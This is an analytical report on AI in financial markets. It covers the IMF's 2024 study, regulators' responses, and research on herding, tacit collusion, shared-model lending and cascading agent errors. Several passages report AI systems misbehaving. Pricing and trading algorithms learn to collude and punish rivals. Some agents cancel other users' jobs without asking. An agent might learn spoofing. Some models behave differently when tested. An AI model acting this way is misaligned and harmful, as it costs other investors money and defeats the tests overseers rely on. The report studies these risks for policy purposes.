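The IMF published the most detailed early study of AI in capital markets as a chapter of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) have since examined much of the same material. The FSB, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis, coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and IOSCO brings together the world's securities regulators.

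### How the IMF studied AI in markets

Little data existed on what AI was doing in markets, so IMF staff met banks, fund managers, exchanges, AI suppliers, rating agencies and academics, and got detailed answers from 27 of them. They also questioned 10 market supervisors, then looked for traces of AI in patents, job adverts, fund holdings and prices. Some of the main figures come from the chapter and others from *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a summary by four IMF officials.

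| What IMF staff measured | Result | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings on algorithmic trading | AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% every year since 2020 | What firms are researching; a filing may never lead to a patent or a product |
| US job adverts for traders, portfolio managers and similar roles | 4.5% mentioned AI in 2019 and 4.9% in 2023, with a peak of 6.6% in 2022 | A small rise that had partly reversed |
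| Money in exchange-traded funds run by AI | Less than $1 billion | These funds were too small to move the market |
| Algorithmic share of US share trading | About 70% | Little about AI, because fixed-rule programs count too |
| Sudden price jumps in 235 US shares, 2007 to 2024 | Jumps confined to one share became rarer | Algorithms may have made trading smoother, but other causes are possible |

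A typical actively managed share fund replaces its holdings much less than once a year, but the AI-driven funds did so about once a month. Three of them traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which Abbas and colleagues treat as a sign that AI could add to herd-like selling. However, turnover includes purchases as well as sales, so it does not show that the three funds were selling the same assets. The IMF's chart also has no ordinary funds for comparison in that month. By contrast, a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, cited in a footnote in the chapter, found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds run by people.

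IMF staff also tested whether markets now react faster to news. They compared 15 releases of Federal Reserve meeting minutes from before the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models with 15 from after it. In the earlier group, the move in US share prices in the first 15 seconds after a release had no apparent relation to the move over the first 15 minutes, but in the later group the two tended to go in the same direction.

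This would make sense if software now reads the minutes within seconds. But in 2017 traders already had simpler text-reading software, and hardly any could have been using a large language model, so the paper's publication is a poor dividing line. Thirty releases are also a small sample, and the staff included only those followed by price moves of more than 0.2 per cent.

The chapter's claims about the future rest mostly on the interviews. Participants expected AI to play a larger part in trading decisions within three to five years, with people still involved, especially in large decisions. They named herding and market concentration among the main dangers. They knew the subject well because they worked directly on AI, but some of them also sold AI products. Their forecast has held up fairly well for professional firms, few of which let agents trade freely in 2026. It did not cover the retail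 customers who have since let agents run their accounts.

One chart links the value of AI in each type of investment to how easily that investment trades. It deserves particular caution because the staff got the ease-of-trading scores by asking a language model.

### Benefits and four channels of risk

The IMF expects AI to make markets more efficient in normal times. For example, corporate bonds have been hard to trade by computer because their contracts are long and differ from one bond to the next. Language models can read these contracts quickly, so more firms might quote prices for the bonds. AI could also help firms manage risk, help supervisors spot unusual trading, and widen access to credit and investment advice in poorer countries.

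The staff identified four channels through which AI could threaten financial stability:

- **Speed and volatility:** AI models might all sell risky assets at once, or shut down when they meet an event unlike anything in their training data.
- **Opacity:** trading might move further towards hedge funds and other non-banks, which already hold over half of the world's financial assets and face lighter rules on explaining their models.
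- **Dependence on suppliers:** the failure of a major AI provider could disrupt markets much as the failure of a clearing house would.
- **Cyberattacks and manipulation:** criminals could use AI to break into firms or spread convincing false news.

Firms' own safety limits can worsen the first channel, as in the 2010 flash crash, when many trading systems paused together and buyers disappeared. Such limits are common. In a Dutch survey of energy traders, 14 of 15 respondents reported limits on positions. IMF staff found some evidence in US data that algorithms withdraw under stress. Traders cancel fewer orders when expected volatility rises. Because high-frequency traders cancel orders constantly, the drop suggests that they have withdrawn.

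The staff also warned that AI agents might interact in complex ways that neither individual firms nor regulators can see. They gave this risk only one line, and their evidence came from theory and simulations. In 2024 they thought the risks from AI in markets were contained and that existing rules addressed many of them.

### What the IMF recommended, and who has acted

**Circuit breakers.** The IMF recommended that exchanges and their regulators check whether their trading halts suit markets in which AI can move prices very quickly, and warned that badly designed halts can make volatility worse. ESMA has since drafted EU standards on circuit breakers, but as part of a general reform of market rules. No major exchange appears to have reset its triggers because of AI.

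**Margin.** Suppose a clearing house raises a fund's required margin (collateral) from $5 million to $8 million on a day when the fund's position loses $4 million. The fund must find $7 million at short notice and may sell other assets to raise it, which pushes their prices down too. If AI makes prices move faster, more funds could face such demands at the same time. The IMF therefore wants regulators, exchanges and clearing houses to review how high margins are in calm periods and how sharply they rise in a crisis. In January 2025 international standard-setters published proposals to make margin demands easier to predict, but that work was a response to the turmoil of March 2020. National regulators and clearing houses still have to put the proposals into practice.

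**Clearing houses.** Abbas and colleagues add that authorities should consider whether clearing houses could withstand an AI-driven crash. International standards require the most important clearing houses to hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members in extreme conditions. Supervisors could add a scenario in which many members' models fail together, but no authority appears to require one.

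**Disclosure by non-banks.** Regulators should make hedge funds, trading firms and other non-banks identify themselves and disclose relevant information about their AI. The IMF suggests a unique identifier for every large trader. US regulators already have much of this information, because the SEC has required large traders in shares to register since 2011 and the CFTC collects ownership reports for futures accounts. Neither agency asks which AI models the traders use. This recommendation is probably the most useful one for spotting similar systems before they all sell at once, and it has made the least progress.

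Authorities should ask firms to regularly map how their AI depends on particular data, models and technology. The IMF pointed out that existing rules make firms consider the combined effect of their models, but not those models' shared dependence on data. The EU has come closest to acting on this recommendation. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. In November 2025, EU authorities used these registers to name a first group of critical suppliers, including the largest cloud companies. The registers can show which banks buy from the same company, but they don't necessarily show which of those banks use the same model to decide when to sell.

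The IMF also made recommendations on suppliers, cyberattacks and over-the-counter markets, where firms trade directly with each other rather than on an exchange. It wants regulators to define "critical" suppliers broadly enough to include the makers of widely used AI models. For over-the-counter markets, it suggests better data on trades, more use of clearing houses and, in an emergency, central bank lending to the banks that quote prices.

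### The turn towards cyber risk

The IMF's later work puts less weight on trading. In December 2025 it held a workshop on how AI might change the world economy and financial system, described in its *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 it warned about cyberattacks that use advanced AI. It estimated that extreme losses from such attacks could leave firms short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

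Banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, and AI makes it much cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in them, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *IMF warns AI fuels security risks in financial sector* (2026). One flaw could therefore disrupt many banks on the same day, even if their trading were not correlated and none of them used AI.

Other bodies have changed their emphasis in the same way. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 about the dangers of the most advanced models. He called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and asked firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). In July, the FPC had reported a significant increase in cyber and operational risks from AI, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid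 AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

In November the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the FSB was worried about the rapid growth of debt that funds AI investment. Lenders could lose money if AI earns less than the borrowers expect, even if financial firms control their own AI systems well.

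### Whether current rules are enough

All four bodies worry about dependence on a few suppliers, and all want better data. They differ more on whether existing rules are adequate.

The FSB's 2024 report on AI identified nearly the same dangers as the IMF's chapter: reliance on suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and weak models or governance. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, summarised the FSB's view that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities but data gaps need more work. National authorities that the FSB interviewed for its 2025 report preferred technology-neutral rules unless AI-specific ones became necessary.

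The FSB then drew up 12 "sound practices" for firms, publishing a draft in June 2026 and the final version that October. The first four cover governance by boards and senior managers, and the rest cover the stages of developing and using AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). In the draft, the FSB said that it was not setting an international standard and had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier models, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. The practices could help a bank avoid a badly tested agent but, like the US guidance on model risk, they give it no reason to find out which other banks use the same agent.

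IOSCO has taken a similar approach, publishing a study of AI in capital markets in March 2025 and a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The toolkit is not binding and covers AI agents as well as older machine learning, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO means it to complement national rules, and it includes ways to monitor dependence on AI suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). IOSCO will next review how firms govern their AI, disclose it and keep records, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

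In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee chose four areas to watch: AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. A year later, the committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

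Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, went further that June in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said (Breeden, 2026). She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. In a Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described this as a possible break with years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient. The speech was more cautious, since Breeden said only that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

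Breeden raised two ideas that go beyond any single firm, both still subjects for research. One is to build public policy goals into agents' objectives, so that an agent might accept a slightly worse price to avoid deepening a crash. The other is a market-wide switch that limits or stops trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The first would be hard to enforce, because a firm whose agent held back would lose money to rivals whose agents did not.

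The FSB's confidence in existing frameworks is difficult to test because few of the authorities it surveyed collect any data on whether AI makes firms trade alike.

### What authorities can and cannot see

That survey appears in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms, often on a voluntary basis. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

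Even simple questions get inconsistent answers. When banks buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own. Authorities also struggle to judge which AI services a firm could not do without, and they have no powers over many AI suppliers.

The FSB suggested indicators for each type of danger:

| Danger | Examples of the FSB's indicators | What they would leave out |
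|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Number of critical services that depend on one AI supplier; how easily firms could replace it | Links between suppliers that firms don't know about |
| Correlated markets | Number of firms using each popular model or data source; how freely AI acts in key markets | Whether the firms' systems would make the same trades |
| Cyberattacks | AI-related attacks on firms and their suppliers | Weaknesses that nobody has found yet |
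| Weak models and governance | Share of AI models in firms' inventories; number of problems that supervisors find | Firms that supervisors rarely inspect |
| Fraud and false information | Cases involving deepfakes; customer complaints | Victims who never realise that AI was involved |

The indicators for correlated markets are all indirect. The Financial Stability Board acknowledged that neither a direct measure of how AI models interact nor stress test results were available. Suppose a regulator learns that 30 funds use the same language model. If 25 use it to summarise reports and five let it trade, that count greatly overstates the danger. The count could also understate the danger, because two funds with different models might still sell together if both read the same news feed.

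Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) worked around the lack of data by studying periods when ChatGPT was out of service. The FSB cites their finding that these outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage works somewhat like an experiment because it removes the same tool from many investors at once. It can show that investors rely on the tool, but not that the tool makes them trade in the same direction.

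### Stress tests of the whole system

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor checks whether each bank has enough capital to survive the same bad scenario. The test usually leaves out most of what happens when the banks and everyone else react to one another. Supervisors run system-wide stress tests in rounds to try to include those reactions.

Suppose the Bank of England asks 20 funds what they would do if share prices fell by 5 per cent, and each plans to sell £100 million of shares. The Bank estimates that the combined sales of £2 billion would push prices down by another 3 per cent. It then asks them what they would do after a fall of 8 per cent. If each now plans to sell £250 million, the Bank has found a selling spiral that no fund could have seen from its own plans.

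The Bank ran its first exercise of this kind, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses. Each firm's plan looked reasonable on its own, but when the Bank compared them, it found that some funds expected to borrow more in a crisis than banks intended to lend them.

The method would need changes to work for AI agents. People can explain over several weeks how they would respond to a price fall, but an agent's developer may not know how the agent would respond. Firms would have to run their agents on the scenario many times, and the Bank would have to feed the combined trades back into the next round within seconds. Some models also behave differently when tested, as Breeden pointed out, so the results could make the market look safer than it is.

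The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets of AI agents to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also suggested a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed computer model in which officials could simulate crises. Officials could test far more scenarios with either than with a survey of firms. But they would have to choose the agents' models, instructions and limits, and they lack reliable data on what firms and retail customers use.

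## How AI systems from different firms affect one another

Researchers face the same shortage of data as officials, so most of the evidence on how AI systems interact comes from experiments and simulations. It concerns four mechanisms, which public debate often lumps together as "herding":

| Mechanism | What happens | Do the systems respond to one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated behaviour | Many systems make the same trade at once | Not necessarily |
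| Tacit collusion | Rivals keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement | Yes, over many rounds |
| Identical decisions from a shared model | Firms that use one model all refuse the same person | No |
| Errors passed along a chain | One system's mistake becomes the next system's input | Yes, mostly in one direction |

### Correlated behaviour: thirty funds with the same model

Suppose a fund's risk model forces it to sell its stake in a company when share prices become too volatile. The sale pushes the company's share price down by 0.2 per cent. The fund passes its stress test, because the test allows the fund's own selling to move the price by up to 1 per cent.

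Now suppose 30 funds hold the same stake, use the same model and have to sell on the same morning. If each sale lowers the price by 0.2 per cent and the effects add up, the price falls by 6 per cent. That triggers stop-losses at ten other funds, which sell automatically once the price has fallen by 5 per cent. If each of those sales also lowers the price by 0.2 per cent, the total fall reaches 8 per cent. Each of the 30 funds' stress tests correctly estimated the effect of that fund's own sale but left out the other 29.

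The example assumes that:

- all 30 funds sell at the same time, and nobody at any of them intervenes;
- each sale moves the price as much as the first one did;
- no bargain hunters step in to buy;
- trading does not pause. US exchanges would probably pause a large company's shares if they fell 6 per cent within five minutes, but perhaps not if the fall took an hour.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Studies of large orders usually find that the effect on price grows roughly with the square root of the amount sold. By that rule, the 30 sales would move the price by only 0.2 × √30, or about 1.1 per cent, and would not trigger any stop-losses. But when buyers disappear, as they did in the 2010 flash crash, each sale can move the price more than the one before. A fall of 6 per cent is therefore plausible in a market under stress, but probably too high for a calm one.

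### Why adding more traders may not help

In a large market, one trader's mistakes often cancel out another's. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out how far this helps when traders make similar mistakes. They looked at the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value does not explain. If this part has variance σ² for each of N traders, and an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average is:

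(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same however many there are.

The researchers then asked seven language models to trade in 64 scenarios. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. By the formula, averaging 30 such models would reduce the variance only to about 0.0104, compared with 0.0007 if their mistakes were independent.

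More capable models traded more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If firms all choose the most capable models on the market, buying from different suppliers might therefore add little variety. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

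Traders can also move together because they copy one another. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating an experiment with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. In the basic version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader is herding if its signal indicates that the asset is worth 0 but it buys because others are buying.

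The models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. When the models traded against their signals, they also traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a bad signal would make the asset worth 30, so it would sell. A trader who also took the earlier trades into account would have valued the asset at 83 and bought it despite the bad signal.

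In a later version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) told the models how to maximise profit. The models then made the same trade whatever their signal in 59 per cent of decisions, and in 47 per cent they followed the crowd because that was the profitable choice. These figures may be a better guide to real trading agents, since firms will want their agents to make money. The models had also picked up some human habits. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colours, using red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

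In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference response to the paper, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public. Real trading agents would therefore have few private signals to follow. The study's comparison with people is also old, since the professionals took part before 2009, and newer models have since overtaken all four that it tested. Even a perfect result would not rule out the thirty-fund example, because those funds sell together without copying each other, as a result of running the same model on the same data.

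Other experiments suggest that how AI systems behave together depends on the type of AI and the task. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Simple learning algorithms withdrew too often when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language models formed different beliefs about what would happen, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. Outside finance, ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study in which groups of language models settled on the same choice, even though there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing.

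### Simulated markets of language-model traders

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. At first all the traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the price stayed closer to the true value. Similar behaviour among traders is useful when the information they share is correct.

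The researchers then gave every model the same kind of misleading commentary in each round, claiming that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. But the researchers also used the commentary to tell the models to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how well they follow instructions. The test also differed from real markets, where news reports rarely all agree and investors can check them against other sources.

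Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated hundreds of agents that traded the way three recent language models had traded in tests. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 per cent to 17.3 per cent. The effect disappeared when the researchers put hard loss limits in software outside the model, which supports keeping limits where an agent cannot change them. The design of those limits also matters, because similar agents may all hit their stop-losses together (*Agentic Trading*, 2026).

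Smaller experiments give mixed results. In *LLM Trading* (2025), language models kept prices close to an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large bubbles that people often create in such experiments. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a market of only AI traders showed human-like biases, although better instructions made it steadier. *Machine Spirits* (2026) used only six agents and 50 trading periods. It found that different language models behaved very differently, so a result from one model may be a poor guide to a market where firms use several.

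All these simulated markets leave out important features of real ones. Professional investors hold many assets, borrow money, face margin calls and can switch off software that behaves strangely. Some of these features would make a crash worse and others would stop it. *Agentic Trading* treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right because they show how a crash could happen but not how likely one is.

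*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), an experiment outside finance, suggests a possible remedy. Groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and chose between two options, and often too many chose the same one. Giving each agent a different number in its instructions raised one model's average from 6.00 completed tasks to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Another model made the same choice every time, whatever number it saw. Adding randomness to trading agents might spread out their orders in a similar way, but a firm would hesitate if it meant selling later than its rivals.

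### Tacit collusion: how trading algorithms can learn to hold back

Competing algorithms may also learn to compete less aggressively with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where a few traders know what an asset is worth. Others trade at random, and a third group ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price.

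An informed trader profits from the gap between price and value, but its own buying narrows the gap. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares that informed traders buy raise the price by $1. Two such traders could each do the following:

| | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Act as a cartel | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
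| One cheats on the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 for the cheat, $13,500 for the other |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by cheating. Members of human cartels usually deal with this by talking to each other, which the algorithms in the study could not do.

The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable every possible order would be in every situation. It mostly chooses the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each trade it updates one entry:

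new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

The algorithms know the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. Nobody tells them that they have a rival.

The algorithms reached collusive profits in two ways. The first depends on a threat of punishment and works when there is little random trading and many investors ignore news. The previous price then shows fairly clearly whether someone traded aggressively. While prices move moderately, both algorithms hold back. If the price moves too far, both trade aggressively in the next period, which cuts everyone's profits. The researchers tested for this pattern by disturbing the price after the algorithms' behavior had stabilized. Small disturbances had no effect, but larger ones set off aggressive trading that faded over about two periods. When the researchers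 hid past prices from the algorithms, the extra profits disappeared.

The second way does not require threats. In a market with a lot of random trading, an aggressive order sometimes makes a large loss through bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's profitability and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit distorts the estimate for less time, because the algorithm keeps using the order and corrects the error. Both algorithms therefore trade too cautiously, which raises their profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

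In the main low-noise case, with two traders and 1,000 simulation runs, Dou and colleagues found that profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Prices also reflected less information, and trading became more expensive for others. According to *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Wharton's interview with two of the researchers, the losers are mainly investors who ignore news when markets are low-noise, and those who trade at random when markets are noisy.

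Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. Although both mechanisms cost other investors money, the objection is stronger for the second, in which each algorithm makes the same mistake, than for the first, in which the algorithms punish aggressive trading.

The results may not carry over to real trading. Both traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, and each asset lasted only one period. In the researchers' theory, collusion through punishment gets harder as the number of informed traders grows, and real markets usually have more than two. The simulations also took 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years, and the market would have changed by then. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but the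 algorithm would then learn against simulated traders, not the firm's actual rivals.

Newer algorithms may learn to collude much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern learning method on two firms that set the price of a product. The algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36 per cent of runs they punished price cuts heavily enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable. Market-making algorithms, which profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices, may also learn to collude. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study by Cont and Xiong in which competing algorithms settled on gaps above the competitive level.

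Language models start with some knowledge of how businesses compete, so they don't need millions of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set product prices for competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Each firm could see its rivals' prices, whereas traders on most exchanges see anonymous orders, so a trading agent would find it harder to tell who had stopped cooperating.

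### One model that refuses the same people everywhere

In lending, a shared model can do harm without moving any price, because every lender may refuse the same creditworthy people. Suppose three lenders each refuse 10 per cent of applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.1 per cent of these applicants, or 100 people out of 100,000. If they use the same model, data and cut-off, all three refuse the same 10,000 people. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference.

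Real lenders fall in between, since they may buy the same credit score but set different cut-offs or add their own data on existing customers. A shared model may also be more accurate than the ones it replaces, which would reduce wrong refusals overall. But according to Ross and colleagues' review, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is better than any firm's alternative. They argue that firms with different methods give people a second chance, because one firm may spot a good candidate whom another has missed.

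Ross and colleagues also cite two studies, led by Bommasani and Toups, which found that systems built on shared models tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. Using different models may not prevent this. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues found that this agreement increases as models improve.

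These studies mostly use one-off decisions and standard test questions. They do not follow people who apply to one lender after another, so they cannot show how many applicants are unable to get credit from any lender. Language models are also a poor stand-in for credit-scoring models, which are usually trained on repayment records.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose a data company's agent misreads a manufacturer's debt as $9 billion instead of $900 million. A research firm's agent uses the figure to write a negative report. A bank's agent reads the report and cuts the manufacturer's credit limit, and a fund's agent sees the cut and sells its shares. Each of the last three agents may have handled its input sensibly. The fund's agent might treat the report and the credit cut as two separate warnings, although both come from the same mistake.

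Some errors are stopped before they affect a trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a test in which 69 per cent of fake news items reached an agent's decision but only 27 per cent changed the trade. Errors that do get through can be very hard to trace. In a general test of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the agent responsible 53.5 per cent of the time, but the step that caused the failure only 14.2 per cent. The investigators in that test could see the whole team's records, whereas in the example above the records would belong to four companies.

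Agents that work for different people can also fail to act on correct information. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which a single agent served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, even though they could message each other, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. As groups grew, fewer agents did anything. Agents from some other companies often cancelled or shrank each other's jobs without asking.

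Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients whose details arrived over several calls. For 80 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5 agents failed to book in time, an agent had all the relevant facts by the end but did not use them. Clearer instructions raised the success rate across all the clinic tests from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

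This evidence concerns poor coordination more than spreading errors, and none of the four settings was financial. The remedies would also be difficult to apply across firms. Paliskara and colleagues could give every agent the same instructions or, in the computing test, appoint a leader for the group, but competing banks and funds write their own instructions, and no agent has authority over all those firms.

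### Evidence from live markets

Ren and colleagues found no study that measured herding among AI agents trading in a live market or recorded coordination between different firms' agents. Hansen and Lee think it is too early to see market-wide effects. The study of ChatGPT outages provides the closest evidence, but it is indirect.

The best real-world evidence of possible collusion comes from shops and petrol stations rather than financial markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, though they had to infer from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not after only one had. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) cautions that such studies cannot separate collusion from the effect of a better pricing model, although the difference between one adopter and two does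 point towards collusion.

The SCHUFA case offers some evidence from real lending about shared models, because banks that nearly always follow a bureau's low score would probably all refuse a person who was given one by mistake. The case included no count of such people.

The data needed to test for correlated trading already exist. Robinhood, for example, could check whether its customers' AI agents buy and sell the same shares at the same time more often than customers who place their own trades do.

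## Do rules for single systems cover systems that interact?

A broker such as Robinhood could check whether its customers' agents trade alike, but no rule specifically requires it to. The case for seeing this as part of a wider gap in the law rests on four premises:

1. Each firm's duties concern its own system.
2. Some harms arise only when several firms' systems interact.
3. No firm can see or test the other firms' systems.
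4. Rules for the whole market do not make up the difference.

If all four premises hold, there are harms that nobody has a duty to prevent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a technical report on agents that work across company boundaries, describes harms that result from many reasonable actions, with "no decisive contributor" for the victims to pursue. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the argument is much stronger for some harms than for others.

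### Testing the premises

Trading firms have some responsibility for how their systems affect the wider market. Article 17 of MiFID II requires a trading firm to prevent its systems from working in a way that may "create or contribute to a disorderly market". A firm can contribute to disorder that others started, so this duty depends on what the rest of the market is doing. A regulator could use the wording to require every firm to test its model as if 30 others were running the same one. However, the duty is to have effective systems and controls, and a firm whose own sale moved the price by 0.2 per cent can argue that its controls worked. Few rules outside trading refer to a firm's effect on the wider market.

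Many harms attributed to interaction also require at least one badly designed system. In the 2010 flash crash, for example, the fund's selling program had no price limit. Other worries concern agents inside a single system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of research, discusses outcomes that emerge when separate agents handle data, strategy, execution and risk. If one firm runs all of these agents, it can test them together, so single-system rules cover the problem.

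*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, cites an experiment in which two language models produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases when combined and under 3 per cent when used separately. But the experiment was about attackers who deliberately combine safe models, so someone was to blame. A shared credit score is a better example of harm from systems that work as intended, because even an accurate score can lead every bank to reject the same creditworthy people.

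A firm can also prepare for its rivals without having their code. Banks test their loans against imagined recessions, and a fund could run its model in a simulator alongside 30 copies of itself. Nugteren recommends similar tests for providers of AI systems, who cannot test against every possible partner but can see how a system behaves under competitive pressure or conflicting instructions. Simulating copies works best when the other systems are similar to the fund's own, and even then the fund has to guess how many to include. The foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same models, and that no single firm can fully assess this.

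Circuit breakers are the best evidence against the claim that market-wide rules fall short, because they halt trading whatever caused the crash. But a halt only gives people time to respond, and circuit breakers do nothing about harm that never moves a price sharply, such as a spread that is always a cent too wide. The argument that the rules leave a gap is therefore stronger for harms that build up slowly or leave no trace in prices than for sudden crashes.

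### Manipulation with and without intent

EU regulators can fine a firm for market manipulation without proving that anyone intended it. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, a firm manipulates the market if its orders give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level. To defend itself, the firm must show that it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that its national regulator has formally accepted. The article mentions algorithmic trading. EU law requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional manipulation.

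The US Commodity Exchange Act depends more on the trader's state of mind. To prove price manipulation, the CFTC must show that the accused was able to influence the price, caused an artificial price, and specifically intended to do so. Since 2011 the CFTC has also had a broader rule against deceptive schemes, which requires only recklessness.

If a firm's agent learns spoofing by itself, the firm has probably broken EU law, regardless of what its staff knew. In the United States, the CFTC would struggle to punish the firm for the first few days of spoofing. If the firm's surveillance then flagged the pattern and managers left the agent running, the CFTC could argue that the managers were reckless.

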